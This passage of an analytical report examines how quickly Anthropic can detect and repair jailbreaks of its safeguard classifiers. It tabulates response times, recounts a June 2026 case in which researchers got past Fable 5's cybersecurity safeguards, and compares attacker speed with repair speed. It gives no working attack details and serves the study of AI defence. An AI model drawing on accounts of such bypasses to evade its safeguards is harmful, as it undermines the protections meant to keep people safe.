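Anthropic's documents give several durations that bear on how quickly the company can respond, but these have different start and end points. The table also includes the times Ming and colleagues reported for Sangfor's guard.

| Time | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 minutes | Reported by Anthropic, 2025 | Creating a new classifier from known jailbreaks |
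| 1 to 2 hours | Reported by Anthropic, 2025 | Evaluating that classifier |
| Days, in some cases | Reported by Anthropic, 2025 | Further delay before deployment |
| 1 to 10 days, "often" | Anthropic's response plan, 2025 | Adjusting the classifiers to fix a weakness |
| 18 days | Dates of one case, June 2026 | From a government order to the announcement of a repaired guard |
| Several weeks | Reported by Anthropic, August 2026 | Rewriting rules, generating data, retraining and checking |
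| 16 to 24 hours | Measured at Sangfor, 2026 | From confirming a threat to a trained guard |

The first three figures, from Anthropic's safeguards report, are the most useful because they divide the work into parts. If deployment took two days, the whole update would take about 50 hours, and creating the classifier would account for little more than 1% of that time. The report doesn't say how often deployment took days, or why.

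Anthropic tested the same process on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming, split in half by date. After training on variants of the first half, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. But it also blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. All the prompts came from one campaign, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outside the campaign would.

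Of the repairs to deployed guards described here, only the June 2026 case has dates. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. On 30 June it announced a retrained classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, and it made the model available again the next day.

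Those 18 days also included talks with the government and a review of the evidence, so the repair may have taken much less time. Anthropic doesn't say when it learned of the method or when the new classifier was ready. Three days after release, the suspension rather than the classifier ended the public's chance to use the method. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

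People disagree about how urgent the repair was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic considers the method minor because weaker public models could find the same software flaws. A company has little reason to hurry if it thinks a jailbreak is minor, so a slow repair of one is poor evidence of how fast the company could fix a serious one.

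Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the best account of the process Sharma and colleagues proposed, from an edited rule to a new classifier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. In testing, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model.

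This update was meant to reduce false positives, and staff could take their time because no attack was under way. Even so, it shows that writing the rules can be the slow step. Language models can turn a rule into thousands of examples in hours, but experts may need weeks to agree on what the rule should say, particularly in a field where the same knowledge is used for both medicine and weapons. In an emergency, staff could write a cruder rule more quickly, but it would lead to more refusals.

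Anthropic's commitments are less specific than these figures. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to damage power grids, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for reported jailbreaks 24 hours a day. Neither commitment includes a deadline for completing repairs. A separate draft scale from Anthropic grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 and allows a higher grade for a weakness that would take a long time to patch, but it sets no repair deadlines either.

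The only deadline in the 2025 report requires a responsible officer to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards. This deadline concerns the safeguards as a whole and doesn't limit how long a particular jailbreak may keep working. When Anthropic first activated these protections, it said only that it expected to have to "rapidly iterate and improve" them.

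None of these figures, including Sangfor's, measures the time from a jailbreak's first use to the deployment of a guard that stops it. Anthropic's approach can prepare a guard for some attacks before they happen, which removes that delay if the guard works.

### How fast attackers find new jailbreaks

Repair time matters more if new jailbreaks appear often. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For that to hold, a new one could appear at most once every 15 to 30 days if each worked for three days before Anthropic stopped it, or once every 50 to 100 days if each worked for ten.

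Outside tests suggest skilled attackers can work much faster than that. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

Less specialised attackers had more trouble. SC Media reports that a public reward programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular simple tasks. The institute's experts report what they find to the developer, so their successes need not become public. Anthropic's estimate could therefore be right even though experts break its safeguards in hours, as long as few people with those skills want to misuse the model or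 publish their methods.
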